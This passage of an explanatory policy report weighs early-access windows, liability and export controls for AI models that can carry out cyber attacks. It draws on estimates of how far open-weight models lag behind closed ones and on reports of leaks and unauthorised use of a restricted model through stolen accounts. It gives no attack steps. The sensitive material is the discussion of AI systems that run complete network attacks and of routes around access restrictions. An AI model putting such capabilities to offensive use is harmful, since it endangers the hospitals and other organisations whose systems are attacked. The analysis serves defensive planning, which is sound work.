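Fast defenders with a three-month window do better than slow defenders with a six-month one. A developer might therefore gain more by paying people to write and install fixes than by extending the window. If attackers are fast and defenders slow, a longer window hardly helps. In Commey's example, where a = 4 and m = 0.5, a one-year window succeeds 11 percent of the time, and an endless one would do no better.

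The formula describes one typical early user. If the early users' software runs on 60 percent of the machines at risk and each user has a 52 percent chance of success, about 31 percent of those machines will be protected on average. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls it sensible to concentrate early access among the largest vendors, because language models work best on widely used software like theirs.

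Assuming a constant rate of deployment is also too optimistic if early users find flaws faster than maintainers can repair them, as happened in Project Glasswing. If a maintainer can repair ten flaws a week and receives fifteen reports, the backlog grows by five a week and each new report waits longer than the last. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models such queues. In its example, AI improves attack and defence by the same factor, and patching keeps up, but attackers still overtake defenders because defenders don't discover flaws fast enough.

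A fix also has to reach users before it protects them. In an experiment for *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used an open-weight model to attack Firefox by studying fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Early users who count a flaw as resolved when they publish the fix will overestimate *m*.

Two models give a best length for the window before release, but neither figure is a good basis for setting a date. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game in which a laboratory chooses a release date and others respond. In its main case, a window of about 168 days was best, better than either immediate release or no release. Some window was still best in at least 80 percent of the variations tested. But Commey points out that the game leaves out attackers who find a substitute on their own.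 Commey's own model, with its standard figures, gives a best window of 1.72 years, nearly four times as long. Commey warns against treating that as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the model allowed.

### Early access combined with liability

Early access doesn't guarantee that anyone uses the time well. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, asks how much of the harm from an attack the defender should have to pay for. In Gans's model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in.

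Making the bank liable for more of the harm gives it a reason to search harder. But full liability can do worse than partial liability, because the attacker knows that the bank's repairs will soon remove the opportunities and hurries to use them. Suppose stricter liability makes the bank spend another $3 million on repairs. That would prevent $4 million of expected harm if the attacker carried on as before, but because the attacker hurries, it prevents only $2 million. Society is then $1 million worse off than under partial liability.

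During an early-access window, the attacker doesn't have the model yet, so the bank can use it without starting this race. Liability should therefore be at least as strict when the window is longer, and full liability is best when the window is long enough. But keeping the model from everyone else also has drawbacks, and if they are large, a shorter window with partial liability may be better.

In Gans's model, withholding, staged access or immediate release can each be the best choice, depending partly on how much people would gain from wide access to the AI model. Leaving liability aside, suppose the first month of preparation would prevent $25 million of harm, the second $15 million and the third $8 million, with smaller gains after that. A two-month window is best if each month's delay costs the public $10 million, while immediate release is better if it costs $30 million. Indefinite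 withholding makes sense only if each further month of preparation would always prevent more harm than the delay costs.

Gans finds that when AI makes both attackers and defenders better at searching, staged access becomes the best choice in more situations. The windows need not be longer, because defenders also work faster.

The model has one bank that can repair its own software, and its policy results apply when the bank's initial exposure is small. A hospital that depends on a supplier for fixes might not be able to do much more in response to stricter liability.

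*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) finds a similar reaction in attackers but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. As a defender gets better at finding flaws, an attacker may at first search harder to keep up, but the chance of a break-in doesn't rise. Once the defender finds and repairs flaws quickly enough, the attacker has no reason to search. The two results are compatible because Gans also counts the cost of the extra defence.

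### How far behind open-weight models are

The best public evidence about substitutes is how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the overall lag at 93 days on 3 December 2026, or about three months. In computer security it was six to seven months in October, according to Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months in July, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

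Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several earlier measurements, and Özcan and colleagues cite one from 2024:

| Date of estimate | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | General, depending on the task | 5 to 22 months |
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
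| October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

Raschka measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open-weight model's score and finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and it had reached 93 days when Raschka measured it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

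The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. The longer lag may be closer to the truth, because developers can train or tune a model on questions they have seen. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

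AISI tested both separate skills and whole attacks. On 70 security tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests and no one was defending the networks. It describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

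Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start with Mythos Preview in April 2026. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks by itself, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). At least one rival therefore caught up well before the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had forecast in June. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

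The defenders thus had four to five months. If attackers had no other route, early users who needed six months on average would have had about a 53 percent chance of finishing in four and a half months (1 − exp(−2 × 0.375)). This calculation differs from Commey's because an open-weight release gives everyone a substitute on the same day. Commey's model assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, which is unrealistic if most of them are waiting for the same Chinese laboratory.

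The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that AI was making cyber attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren, who considers the debate about restricting Mythos moot, takes this to mean that the alliance no longer believes it can keep these abilities from attackers. Keeping them from attackers for several years may be impossible, but a delay of four or five months is useful if defenders repair important software in that time.

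A rival can also choose what to release. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing its weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held since July, while the capabilities of downloadable models have grown.

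Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. A state or a large criminal group could rent them, but most small hospitals could not. Smaller models are far cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

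These figures are all about models, but the university team's agent is mostly code and prompts that run on someone else's model. Skilled attackers can write their own agents, as at least one did before ARTEX came out, so a six-month lag between models doesn't mean that withholding this agent would delay them by six months.

### Leaks, theft and stolen accounts

Attackers can gain access to a restricted system without waiting for a rival's release. In *Who Pays?*, the Washington think tank CSIS mentions reports of unauthorised use of Mythos despite heavy restrictions, and a leak of source code for Anthropic's Claude. CSIS doubts that Anthropic can keep its models completely sealed.

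These two incidents are less serious than the leak of Meta's first LLaMA weights. Once Anthropic notices someone using Mythos without permission, it can still block them, and nobody can run the model from source code without the weights. But an attacker may not need a permanent copy, since a few days with a stolen account could be enough to find one valuable flaw.

In Commey's model, the rates for separate routes add up. Suppose the attackers' rate of 0.95 a year consists of 0.20 from theft and leaks, 0.25 from building their own system and 0.50 from rivals' releases. Security that stopped all theft and leaks would reduce the total to 0.75 and lengthen the average wait from about 13 months to 16. The extra delay of about three months is worth having, but it is small for perfect security. Security becomes more valuable when a model is far ahead of its rivals, because theft may then be the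 only quick route.

### What export controls can and can't do

A government can require a licence before a company gives foreigners access to a model. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the US directive of June 2026 also cut off Americans because Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. A licence requirement can also cover weights, but only before publication, and American rules don't bind a laboratory in Beijing publishing its own model.

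Chip controls act earlier, at the training stage, because a laboratory needs a great many processors to train a leading model. Commey thinks they may slow the training of future substitutes but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. The controls changed in January 2026, when the US government began deciding case by case whether to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to approved users in China, rather than presuming it would refuse.

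China's rules have a similar gap. They regulate companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public, but provide no way to recall copies of Chinese models that people abroad have downloaded. The American government supports open-weight models at home, which may help American defenders, but anyone abroad can also use those models as substitutes for withheld ones.

### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six things a release decision depends on that nobody has measured. For each, the available evidence covers something related:

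| Not measured | Closest available evidence |
|---|---|
| How long skilled attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route | Release dates of comparable open-weight models |
| How long ordinary defenders take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them | The same release dates, hardware requirements and prices |
| How long defenders take to turn access into working protection | Counts of flaws found, and of some that maintainers fixed |
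| How many attackers can act only because of a public release, and how much harm they do | Counts of ARTEX installations, which include honest testers |
| How much extra protection comes from wider access, and whether attack or defence is cheaper | Examples of outside patches, and prices of simulated attacks |
| How often safeguards block legitimate defenders, and how long they wait for an exception | Single incidents, such as Hugging Face's |

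The third may be the easiest to measure, because developers could require early users to report it. The US government had a good opportunity to measure it when it set up Gold Eagle in July 2026. This clearing house collects flaws found with AI, checks them and passes them on to defenders of critical systems. Its announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repairs the flaws.

The attackers' waiting time is much harder to measure, because a criminal group that has stolen a model has strong reasons to hide it. Investigators can sometimes work out which model a group used in a known attack, as they did with many ARTEX installations. This shows that the group had a substitute by the date of the attack, but it may have had one for months before then.

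The university team could collect some of this evidence for its own agent. It could record when each early user gets access, when each fix is written and when it reaches people's machines, and check monthly for comparable public agents. Commey recommends reconsidering a release decision when a foreign rival publishes new weights, running a model becomes much cheaper, people remove its safeguards, or defenders fail to deploy the protection they promised. If skilled attackers can already download an equally good agent, the team should ask whom its restriction still delays.
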